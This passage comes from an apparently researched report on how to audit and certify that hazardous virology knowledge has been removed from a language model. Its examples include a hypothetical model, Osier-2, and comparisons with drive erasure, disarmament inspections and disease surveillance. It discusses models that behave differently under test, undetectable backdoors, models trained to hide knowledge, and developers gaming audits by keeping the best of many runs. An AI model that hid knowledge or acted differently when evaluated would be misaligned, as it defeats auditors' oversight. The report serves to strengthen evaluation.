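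Evaluators can also choose which measures to combine into an overall score. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. It scored each method on forgetting, on how closely the resulting model's traces of the deleted data matched a reference model's, and on general usefulness, then took the harmonic mean, an average that a single low score pulls down sharply. The last column leaves out the match with the reference model.

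| Model | Forgetting | Match with reference | Usefulness | All three combined | Without the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Dropping one measure moves GradDiff from last of the eight methods to first, and SimNPO from first to sixth. The reference model, at 0.47 by the same formula, would rank behind six of the eight. As with RULE's very low leak rates, scoring as more forgetful than the reference model is not a sign that a model lacks the knowledge.

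Looking inside the model doesn't settle the matter, because internal measures disagree too. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a measure that works by transplanting hidden states. They run the reference model on a question, copy its hidden state at one layer into the original model, and record how far the log-probability of the true answer falls. They call this fall Δ₁. Repeating the step with the unlearned model's hidden state gives a second fall, Δ₂. The share of the knowledge erased at that layer is

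erased = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If the unlearned model's hidden state still contains the fact, the original model can use it, and Δ₂ stays near zero. The final score averages over the layers that held the knowledge, with more weight for those that held more of it.

For one question, whose answer was "historical fiction", this score was 0.21, suggesting that the fact was mostly still there. An older method, which reads each layer directly through the model's final decoder, gave 0.80, suggesting that the fact was mostly gone. Lee and colleagues think the unlearning had shifted the hidden states into a form that the decoder couldn't read but the original model's later layers could.

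The test result also depends on the kinds of questions asked. In a model that had learned to answer "I don't know", the average score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind, including names and book titles. A developer who tested mainly yes-or-no questions could report that most of the knowledge was gone.

Researchers have started to test the measures themselves. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the TOFU facts and 30 without, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups and whether its results on unlearned models held after compression and brief retraining. Lee and colleagues extended this to 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. One measure, Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, came second at separating the groups, with 0.95 out of 1, but scored only 0.23 for stability under retraining. In October,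 *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied the same two checks to measures for models that also handle images.

These comparisons also depend on the formula used to score the measures. A version of ROUGE that uses reworded answers scored 0.72 overall in Dorna and colleagues' comparison but 0.21 in Lee and colleagues', although both used TOFU and a Llama model with a billion weights. One difference is that Lee and colleagues also penalised a measure when its readings fell after compression or rose too slowly after retraining. Their own measure ranked first under their revised formula. It may well deserve that rank, but they haven't tested it on hazardous knowledge, and its 0-to-1 scale requires a reference model.

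### The best of twenty

Luck can also get a model through. Osier-2's certificate allows a score up to 5 points above the reference model's, with 95% confidence. Suppose that the luck of which 400 questions come up moves the measured gap with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. This is about right if the laboratory already knows the reference model's score precisely. To keep the risk of passing a model at the 5-point limit down to 5%, the laboratory must demand a measured gap of at most

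5 − 1.645 × 2.4 ≈ 1.1 points.

Suppose Pellworth commissions twenty evaluations, each with fresh questions, and submits only the best result. If each evaluation has a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| True gap | Chance of passing one evaluation | Chance that the best of twenty passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5% | 64% |
| 6 points | 2.0% | 33% |
| 7 points | 0.7% | 12% |
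| 8 points | 0.2% | 4% |

The trick works best for models that narrowly fail. A laboratory that used no safety margin, and passed any measured gap of 5 points or less, would be much easier to fool. A model with a true gap of 8 points would pass a single evaluation 11% of the time, and at least one of twenty evaluations 89% of the time.

If the laboratory knows about all twenty evaluations, it can correct for them by allowing each a 0.25% risk instead of 5%. To pass, Osier-2 would then have to score at least 1.7 points below a model that never learned the subject. With about 1,170 questions per evaluation instead of 400, the largest measured gap that passes would stay at 1.1 points.

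Trying many versions of a model is ordinary engineering, and Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials. The practice becomes a problem only when the score used to choose a version also appears on the certificate. Testing the chosen version once more on new questions brings the risk back to 5%.

### Deliberate deception

A developer could also deliver a model that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. The laboratory could make the test harder to recognise by opening ordinary customer accounts and mixing its questions with everyday ones, which is the nearest equivalent of testing a car on the road. But this would not reveal behaviour that appears only on inputs the laboratory never tries.

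Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that certain simple classifiers can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even from the full weights and training data. The proof doesn't extend to language models, but it means a certifier can't assume that a thorough inspection would expose whatever a dishonest developer had hidden. A certificate should therefore state only that the laboratory found no concealed knowledge. Stronger assurance against deception requires supervising the training.

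### Making the test harder to game

Keeping the questions secret prevents Pellworth from targeting them, which would be the easiest way to pass without removing the knowledge. But its staff could record the questions during a test on the company's servers, so the laboratory needs a new set for every certificate. WMDP cost over $200,000 for 3,668 questions and the accompanying texts, or roughly $55 a question. If a third of the new questions could also be guessed from the options, the laboratory would have to write nearly 600 to keep 400, which would cost about $32,000. Questions on practical virology would probably cost more. New sets will differ in difficulty, but the laboratory can allow for this by giving each set to the reference model as well.

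Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for guessable questions. O'Brien and colleagues could find the 405 such questions in WMDP only because the benchmark is public. Publishing even old questions may be unwise when they concern viruses. The laboratory should at least run the options-only check itself, which takes little computing.

The auditor should also choose the attackers, and Pellworth should not learn in advance what they will try. At the prices used earlier, a team of one engineer working for four weeks with a $10,000 computing budget would cost about $25,000 in total. Different teams will get different results, so a developer may fairly complain that its certificate depended on which team attacked the model.

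It may also object that the attack taught the model the answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its score rose on questions about the others. The model was older than TOFU, so it had no prior knowledge of these authors and must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. Attack prompts can also supply answers. Feng and colleagues estimated that a 100-token prompt from earlier work could hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode the answers behind its 55% score on WMDP. This shows only that the prompt could have contained the answers. In a more direct test, they optimised a prompt on a copy of a model that had memorised WMDP's biology questions. The same prompt then raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Running every attack on the reference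 model too would answer these objections, but it roughly doubles the computation required.

Registering the test plan in advance guards against choosing favourable metrics and repeating runs until the model passes. Before testing starts, the laboratory would file the checkpoint's hash, the measures, the number of runs, the attackers' budgets and the rule for passing, and it would later publish every result. The register also has to list every laboratory that Pellworth hires. Otherwise the company could commission twenty of them and show the regulator only one report. A fixed plan makes testing less flexible, and testers often discover the best attack halfway through. One solution is to let them add attacks that can fail the model but can't reverse a failure, though each added attack gives an adequate model another chance to fail by bad luck.

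Open-ended tasks are harder to pass by exploiting the test's format, and Feng and colleagues want evaluations to include free writing. Grading is the main expense. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each of 400 answers and charges $100 an hour, one round costs $10,000, and repeating it for 11 attacks costs $110,000. Grading with a language model would cost far less, but the model might be as unreliable as the judge in Gupta and colleagues' study.

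Finally, the certifier could offer a reward to anyone who breaks the certificate within its stated budget. This brings in people whom neither Pellworth nor the laboratory would have thought of hiring. The reward has to be large. If an attempt costs $25,000 and has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be at least $250,000 for participants to break even on average. The certifier would also have to vet participants, since it would be paying them to extract dangerous knowledge. An unclaimed prize is only modest evidence that the certificate holds, because someone who wanted the knowledge for an attack would have no reason to report a success.

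## Auditing weapons-relevant knowledge without spreading it

The people who test Osier-2 need dangerous material. To check that a model can't explain how to make a virus more transmissible, somebody has to write questions about it and hold the correct answers. Somebody also has to keep a list of the documents Pellworth removed. A thief who got the answer key would have much of the knowledge Pellworth wanted to withhold. The questions alone would show which steps experts consider important, and the list would show which documents to read.

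### Questions cleared of the most sensitive material

Auditors can reduce the danger by asking about less hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels. In biology, the lowest is general knowledge that a model should keep, the next is expert-level virology, and the highest is how to make a weapon. The benchmark's questions come from the middle level. They cover precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, components of it, and topics close to it, so a model that fails them probably lacks the most dangerous knowledge too.

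Li and colleagues screened the questions in three steps. Experts flagged any that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped those at once. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess the set against US export controls.

The screening removed 122 biosecurity questions and left 1,520 (the version that O'Brien and colleagues used has 1,273). The team kept the 122 as a private set to test whether the public questions were a fair substitute for them. Two models scored about the same on the private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning.

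With only 122 questions, though, chance alone can move a score by about 8 points either way, which is more than the 5-point margin in Osier-2's certificate. Reducing this chance variation to 2 points would take nearly 2,000 private questions, which somebody would have to guard. The comparison also tested only one unlearning method, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. Such a broad method might lower both scores together, while filtering out particular papers might not. Che and colleagues' later comparison of WMDP with the UK institute's own biology test was less encouraging.

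Screening also leaves gaps in what the test covers. Li and colleagues could not list some areas of biology publicly, and they included only historical cases on the release of a pathogen. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one way of making a chemical might suggest another that starts from different materials. Proxy questions about the first method wouldn't reveal this.

### Hashed answer keys

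Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing the questions but only hashes of the answers:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, then computes a hash from each answer combined with its question. Nobody can run this calculation backwards.
2. An auditor collects the questions and hashes and sends the questions to the other experts, who return hashes of their own answers.
3. The auditor drops any question with too few answers or with hashes that disagree. She can therefore check the questions' quality without learning a single answer.
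4. She publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer hashes its model's answers and counts the matches.

Two hashes match only if the answers are identical to the last character. The method therefore suits questions with one short answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, but it can't test whether a model can plan an experiment. It also errs in the developer's favour, because it marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently.

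Anyone can guess an answer, hash the guess and compare. To slow this down, Bricman suggests a hash function that takes one processor core about a minute per guess.

| What somebody has to try | Guesses | Longest time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, as in WMDP | 4 | 4 minutes |
| A model's 100 most likely answers | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A list of 10,000 chemicals | 10,000 | 7 days |

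The second row is the most worrying for a removal audit. Bricman acknowledges that a model that usually answers wrongly can still produce a good shortlist of answers. An attacker could need weeks in a laboratory to check each one, but would need only a minute with a published key.

A developer could also misreport its score, so an outside laboratory would still have to run the test. The laboratory could then keep the hashes private too, and hashing would mainly protect the answers if someone stole the laboratory's files.

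The questions stay readable, which is a risk in itself. Bricman cites a 2004 article in The Atlantic about files from an al-Qaeda computer, which suggest that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly voiced concern about how simple they were to produce. He proposes hiding the important questions among many less sensitive ones. But if only 40 of 400 questions are important, a model could score 90% without answering any of those, or 10% by answering only those. An auditor who knows which questions are important can score those alone, but the statistical error is about three times as large with 40 questions as with 400.

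### Tests that nobody can watch

If the test runs in a sealed environment such as an enclave, Pellworth never sees the questions, so the laboratory could reuse all 400 for later certificates instead of paying for a new set each time.

The drawback is that nobody reads the model's replies. When Schnabl and colleagues ran MMLU in their prototype, the model scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding replies that the grading program couldn't interpret. That 6-point difference is larger than Osier-2's margin. In a removal audit, every such reply would count as ignorance, and some unlearned models write a lot of gibberish. The sealed program should at least report how many replies it couldn't interpret.

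Even a single overall score can reveal something about the questions if a developer can request it repeatedly. Bricman points out that someone who changes one answer and checks the new total learns whether that answer was right. Pellworth could similarly submit versions of Osier-2 with different topics removed and work out from the scores what the laboratory tests. A limit on submissions would make this harder, and would also stop Pellworth from picking the best of twenty results.

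### Government evaluators

Much important information about nuclear weapons is secret by law, so a private laboratory can't write a complete answer key for testing models. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA experts tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That November, Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings because of the nature of the work.

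More is public about the next stage, which Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes. After a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. The agency had written the list at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The company then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, and the agency checked the classifier's labels. The two organizations did this without sharing NNSA's secrets or Anthropic's user data.

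The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. By the zero-failure formula, with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

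These figures describe a filter that monitors conversations, so a certifier could learn nothing from them about the knowledge in Claude itself. Anthropic's account doesn't include what the year of testing found about that knowledge.

The arrangement could still be a model for a removal audit. An agency could give Pellworth a list of subjects it is free to share, let the company remove them, and then test Osier-2 with classified questions. But Barez and colleagues stress that unlearning depends on identifying the target knowledge accurately, and Pellworth would be working from an incomplete description. If Osier-2 failed, the agency might not be able to explain why.

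The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, but gives no results. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An audit of knowledge removal would need the same access, because otherwise the auditor could mistake a refusal for missing knowledge. Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

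Anthropic also works with the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers were more effective with deeper access, and that both organizations helped the company see where it needed more evidence.

Classified testing also requires computers that can handle classified data. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, for data up to the level of Secret and Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets). The agency presented it as part of its digital modernization.

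Government testing can stop for reasons unrelated to the model. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). If a removal certificate had required regular retests by NNSA, nobody could have been sure the retests would go ahead.

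President Trump later signed an executive order that lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The four-week attack in Osier-2's certificate would take up almost all of that month, even if the testers started on the first day.

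### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

If the questions, answers and transcripts are all secret, the public sees only the verdict. Second-hand accounts of secret tests can be unreliable, as a case from June 2026 shows. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. An anonymous official told Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment. Mythos was being tested on computer systems, not for knowledge removal, but accounts of a certification test could be unreliable in the same way if officials described the results from memory.

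The certifier can publish much more than the verdict without revealing any of the test questions. The model's hash, the test plan, the number of questions, the attackers' budget and the scores of both Osier-2 and the reference model are probably safe to release. The laboratory can also combine the secret evidence with a long random number and publish a hash of the result. If another team later gets access to the evidence, it can confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published.

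Outsiders could also learn whether the secret questions work. Suppose a regulator gives the laboratory ten unlabelled models, five that have the knowledge and five that never learned it, and publishes how well the laboratory sorts them. A laboratory that guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting all ten correctly. Some of the five that have the knowledge should be trained to hide it, since these are the hardest to tell from models that never learned it.

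A second cleared team could repeat the audit if it had the same access to the model, the earlier checkpoint and the reference model. Rerunning the first team's questions would catch mistakes in grading. Writing new questions would also test whether the first team had covered the subject properly. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of missing knowledge that remains. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each team's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a topic missing from a classified guide they both use, both miss it 11% of the time.

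A team from another country might be more independent, but secrecy rules could keep it out. Ten days after the executive order, the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for all customers, although it thought the government's security concern didn't justify this. Under such a directive, a British team would need an exception to repeat an American audit.

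Publishing failures is also risky. If a public register showed that Osier-2 had failed on virology, attackers would know which model to try. The register could list the test immediately and include the result only after Pellworth has fixed or withdrawn the model.

### When the removal record becomes a guide

A record of what a developer removed can help people find that material, and a more precise filter produces a more useful record. In the earlier example of Pellworth's filter, only about one discarded document in 800 is hazardous, so a thief with the list would still have to search through many harmless documents. If the filter had 44% precision, nearly half the documents on the list would be hazardous. A classifier that scores documents by how dangerous they are could be even worse, because a thief could use it to rank new material.

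Publishing a hash of each removed document could still reveal which documents were removed. Most of them are probably public, so anyone could hash a large collection of papers and look for matches. Adding a secret random number to each document before hashing prevents that, and the laboratory can still check the list if Pellworth gives it the numbers.

A removable module is riskier because it contains the knowledge itself. Anyone who stole both the module and the cleaned model could put them back together, as Jin and colleagues did with their removed experts. Deleting the module would be safest, but a second team would lose the best way to show that its questions can detect the knowledge.

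Some developers may also want to keep the full model for legitimate work. Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned version to ordinary customers and the original to approved users, such as virology researchers. The developer would have to verify who those users are and why they want the original. If Pellworth needs its old checkpoint only for audits, it could encrypt the file and split the key with the regulator, so that neither could open it alone.

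## How deletion and dismantlement are certified in other fields

Pellworth could erase Osier-2's old checkpoint and wipe every drive that held it, instead of sharing the checkpoint's key with the regulator. Companies already get certificates for this kind of erasure. Other fields have long certified that weapons, diseases or bacteria are gone.

### Erasing a drive

American organisations that wipe storage media mostly follow NIST's Special Publication 800-88. Its second revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". That level of effort is much like a recovery cost, but people easily leave it out. Cyber Compliance Watch's summary of the document replaces the phrase with "regardless of the effort applied". A salesman describing Osier-2's certificate could omit its $10,000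 budget in the same way.

There are three ways to remove data from a drive. Clearing overwrites the storage that an ordinary user can reach, purging uses stronger methods that should prevent recovery even in a laboratory, and destroying means shredding, melting or burning the drive.

If a drive has encrypted all its data from the start, its owner can purge it by erasing only the key and leaving the encrypted data in place. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible 128-bit key. Some unlearning methods also leave the knowledge in place and block access to it, but nobody can do a similar calculation for them. Shone and Dunlap partly reversed some of these methods by restoring a few dozen neurons.

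The drive's owner or a contractor fills in the certificate, which lists the drive's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the people who did and checked the work. Blancco, which sells erasure software, explains that the new revision separates verification, which confirms that the operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is effectively gone. A log showing that Pellworth ran its unlearning program would provide only verification.

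For *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues took drives apart and read the memory chips directly. One drive had reported a successful erasure although all its data was still on the chips. An auditor who sees only a model's answers is like someone who checks such a drive only through its ordinary connector.

Certificates also depend on knowing where the drives are. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million. The firm had hired a moving company with no experience of data destruction to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. Some ended up for sale online with customers' data still on them. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume in the July 2025 draft of the guidelines that an organisation can locate its sensitive data, and they treat how to do so as outside the document's scope.

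An owner who doesn't know where a file is stored on a drive can destroy the file by shredding the whole drive. But Pellworth wants to keep the rest of Osier-2, and it can't identify the weights that hold the virology knowledge.

### Correct and complete declarations

Disarmament inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything it lists is as described, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. They can check correctness by inspecting each listed item, and they can watch the state destroy it. To check completeness, they have to search for undeclared items.

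The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on checking that states' nuclear declarations were correct. An oral history from PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes how experiences in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa in the 1990s changed that focus and led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

South Africa declared its nuclear material in 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to "verify the completeness of the inventory", as the Belfer Center recounts. The IAEA submitted a report in September 1992. Six months later, President de Klerk disclosed that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. South Africa maintained that it had destroyed all the weapons' components, even the drawings and computer software, according to NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023).

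Destroying the records made the history of South Africa's nuclear weapons program harder to check. South African History Online reports that inspectors used thousands of pages of other documents to reconstruct how much weapons material the country had produced. In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed the dismantlement of six finished weapons and an unfinished seventh.

The reconstruction was possible because uranium obeys a conservation law. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave it in the product or the waste, so

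P = F · (x_F − x_W) / (x_P − x_W),

where P and F are the masses of product and feed, and the three x's are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the waste and the product. Take an invented plant that processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, with 0.711% uranium-235, into a 90% product and waste with 0.46%. It must have made about 280 kilograms. If the true figure for the waste was 0.44%, it made about 22 kilograms more, which is close to the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. Even good accounts leave room for something to be missing.

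Knowledge has no such balance. An auditor can count the tokens Osier-2 was trained on, but no quantity in its weights has to equal that count.

For years, inspectors in Syria could confirm the destruction of declared chemical weapons and production facilities but could say little about whether the declaration was accurate. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Its watchdog, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Other countries helped destroy the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. By October 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

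In *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026), the OPCW still did not consider Syria's declaration "accurate and complete". It had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. Syria had declared 26 locations, but over 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025 and found at least four that Syria may have to declare. They also reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

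The same report announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The discovery was possible because the government that took power in December 2024 had given inspectors access to sites and documents, according to UN News (2026). Syria amended its declaration again in June. In August inspectors confirmed that the stocks matched the new declaration and that 42 aerial bombs had been irreversibly destroyed, a UN official told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In November an inspection team identified what it believed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

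The OPCW had long known that the declaration had gaps, but it needed the help of a willing government to find the bombs. Pellworth's auditor would similarly depend on the company's staff and records to learn of other checkpoints that contain the virology knowledge.

Like a declaration of chemical weapons, a forget set can be correct but incomplete. The OPCW confirmed that particular items had been destroyed but refused to call the declaration complete. A removal certificate could likewise report separately on the tested knowledge and on whatever else might remain.

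### Comparing warheads without revealing their design

Future treaties might require inspectors to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead. The owner would not let them measure it in detail, because the measurements would reveal its design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

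1. The owner secretly loads a set of detectors with starting counts. Each count is a fixed total minus the number of neutrons that should reach that detector through a genuine warhead.
2. The inspectors direct neutrons through the object, and the detectors add the neutrons that arrive to their starting counts.
3. If the object matches the genuine warhead, every detector ends near the fixed total.

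Suppose three detectors should receive 3,000, 1,200 and 400 neutrons, and the fixed total for each is 5,000. The owner loads them with 2,000, 3,800 and 4,600. With a genuine warhead, all three end near 5,000, with some random variation, so the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. If material is missing, more neutrons get through and some totals are too high.

The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors with counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the accepted warhead and which on the other object. A cheating owner has a 50% chance of passing one round, but less than a 0.1% chance of passing ten.

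The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations, and some of the same researchers later tested the idea on metal cubes. Like a hash, the method shows that two things match, but not whether the owner has more warheads elsewhere. It also requires a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Pellworth has no full-size reference model, and even if it did, two models could lack the same knowledge but have very different weights.

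### Declaring an area free of a disease

The World Organisation for Animal Health officially recognises countries as free of certain livestock diseases, on the basis of evidence that their governments submit. Part of the evidence usually comes from testing animals. If a share p of the animals is infected and the test detects an infected animal with probability Se (its sensitivity), then the chance that a random sample of n animals includes at least one positive is

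1 − (1 − p · Se)^n.

With a perfect test, this is the zero-failure formula used earlier for leaks. It assumes a large population and no false alarms, which vets can rule out by retesting positive animals with a more exact method. Vets also have to choose p, called the design prevalence, because no sample can exclude a single infected animal in a whole country.

Suppose a vet wants a 95% chance of detecting a disease if it infects at least 2% of a country's sheep, and her test has a sensitivity of 80%. Then p · Se is 0.016, and

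n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.016) ≈ 186 sheep.

| Test sensitivity | Sheep needed for a 95% chance | Chance of detection with 149 sheep |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 95% |
| 80% | 186 | 91% |
| 30% | 498 | 59% |

For Osier-2, p could be the share of virology questions that the model can still answer, and Se the chance that a recovery attempt extracts one of those answers. If p is 2% and Se is 20%, testing 400 randomly chosen questions once each has only an 80% chance of revealing at least one remaining answer. Raising that chance to 95% takes 748 questions.

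Vets can measure a test's sensitivity on animals they know are infected. The laboratory could similarly try its attacks on models trained to hide knowledge, but Osier-2 may hide it differently.

Infection also spreads, which is the main justification for a design prevalence. A contagious disease that has reached only a few sheep will probably soon infect many more, so a later survey should find it. Knowledge doesn't spread through a finished model, so if Osier-2 retains one dangerous method, next year's test will be no more likely to find it.

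Polio surveillance has failed in places health workers could not reach. In September 2015 the World Health Organization took Nigeria off its list of countries with endemic polio, after more than a year without a known case of the wild virus. New cases appeared in Borno state in August 2016, and genetic analysis suggested that the virus had been circulating there undetected since 2011. An armed insurgency had kept health workers out of much of the state, and the many tests done elsewhere revealed little about those areas. A removal test with no questions about some area of virology can likewise miss knowledge that a model retains in that area.

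### Sterile drugs

For drugs sterilised in their final containers, the usual standard is at most a one-in-a-million chance that a container holds a living microbe. Testing can't establish that, because each test uses up the container and the standard test for a large batch takes 20 containers.

| Contaminated containers in the batch | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% |
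| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% |

Manufacturers therefore validate the process, and regulators inspect the records and the factory. At a constant temperature, heat kills microbes at a steady rate. If N₀ is the starting number and D the time that it takes to kill 90% of them, the average number left after a time t is

N = N₀ · 10^(−t/D).

Suppose a test strip carries a million heat-resistant spores with a D of two minutes, meaning that every two minutes of treatment kills 90% of those still alive. After 12 minutes, one spore survives on average, and a laboratory can confirm this by experiment. After 24 minutes, the average is one surviving spore per million strips, which no practical experiment could confirm. The manufacturer relies on a formula to extrapolate from the first figure to the second.

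Nobody has found a similar law for unlearning. The closest equivalent for data filtering might be running several filters in turn. If one filter with 99% recall leaves 600 hazardous documents, a second with the same recall would leave six, provided the two make independent mistakes. They probably don't, because a protocol in an unusual language could easily get past both.

Heat sterilization would ruin some drugs, so manufacturers fill the containers under sterile conditions instead. They validate the filling line by running thousands of containers of nutrient broth through it, in which any microbe would grow. An auditor who plants hazardous documents in Pellworth's raw data tests the filter in much the same way.

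Validating a sterilisation process protects nobody if the company doesn't follow it. In 2012, steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the United States that killed at least 64 people. Massachusetts inspectors found that the company had routinely failed to sterilise products for the required 20 minutes. A sample from one of the contaminated lots had passed an outside laboratory's sterility test. When the Food and Drug Administration tested 50 vials from that lot, all of them contained living microbes.

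### Models destroyed by order of a regulator

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy AI models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over images of shoppers.

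These orders covered any model the company had built even partly from the data. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. Rite Aid also had to tell outside firms that had received the images to delete them, and ask them for written confirmation.

The FTC could demand further documents and seek penalties for false statements. But the orders did not require an independent expert to search the companies' servers for copies, so the main evidence of destruction was each company's own statement.

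An earlier case shows how such assurances can fail. In 2015 Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, and demanded that everyone involved delete it. Cambridge Analytica and others certified that they had, but in March 2018 Facebook acknowledged reports that some of the data still existed. A sworn statement to a regulator should carry more weight than those certificates, which went to a private company, but it is no easier to check.

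Destroying a whole model at least avoids the question of what knowledge it contained. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that remedies should match the seriousness of the violation, which could mean targeted unlearning in some cases and destruction of the whole model in others. After unlearning, the regulator would again need evidence about what knowledge remained. Pellworth could still use an FTC-style statement for the old checkpoint, which it can delete completely. The statement would have to cover backups and copies on employees' computers.

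### Copying and relearning

To replace the 42 bombs it destroyed, Syria would need materials and a factory that inspectors might notice. Copying a weights file, by contrast, takes minutes and leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A certifier can watch Pellworth delete one copy of the old checkpoint without learning whether there is another.

Deleting every copy would not stop anyone with Osier-2's weights from teaching it the subject again, because the papers would still be in libraries and online.

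The IAEA could confirm that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, even though the engineers presumably still remembered much about building them after the drawings were gone. Building another weapon would have required enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure. Osier-2's certificate concerns the knowledge itself, which the IAEA never had to show was gone.

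## Who must prove removal, and to what standard

For years the OPCW refused to call Syria's chemical weapons declaration complete, without having to prove that Syria was hiding anything. Syria had to satisfy the inspectors, so their doubts counted against Syria. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, so the same doubts would have helped the accused.

A rule on removal certificates needs to specify who has the burden of proof and what standard of proof applies. The side with the burden loses if the evidence is unclear, and the standard determines how strong the evidence must be for that side to win.

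### Two verdicts from the same failed attacks

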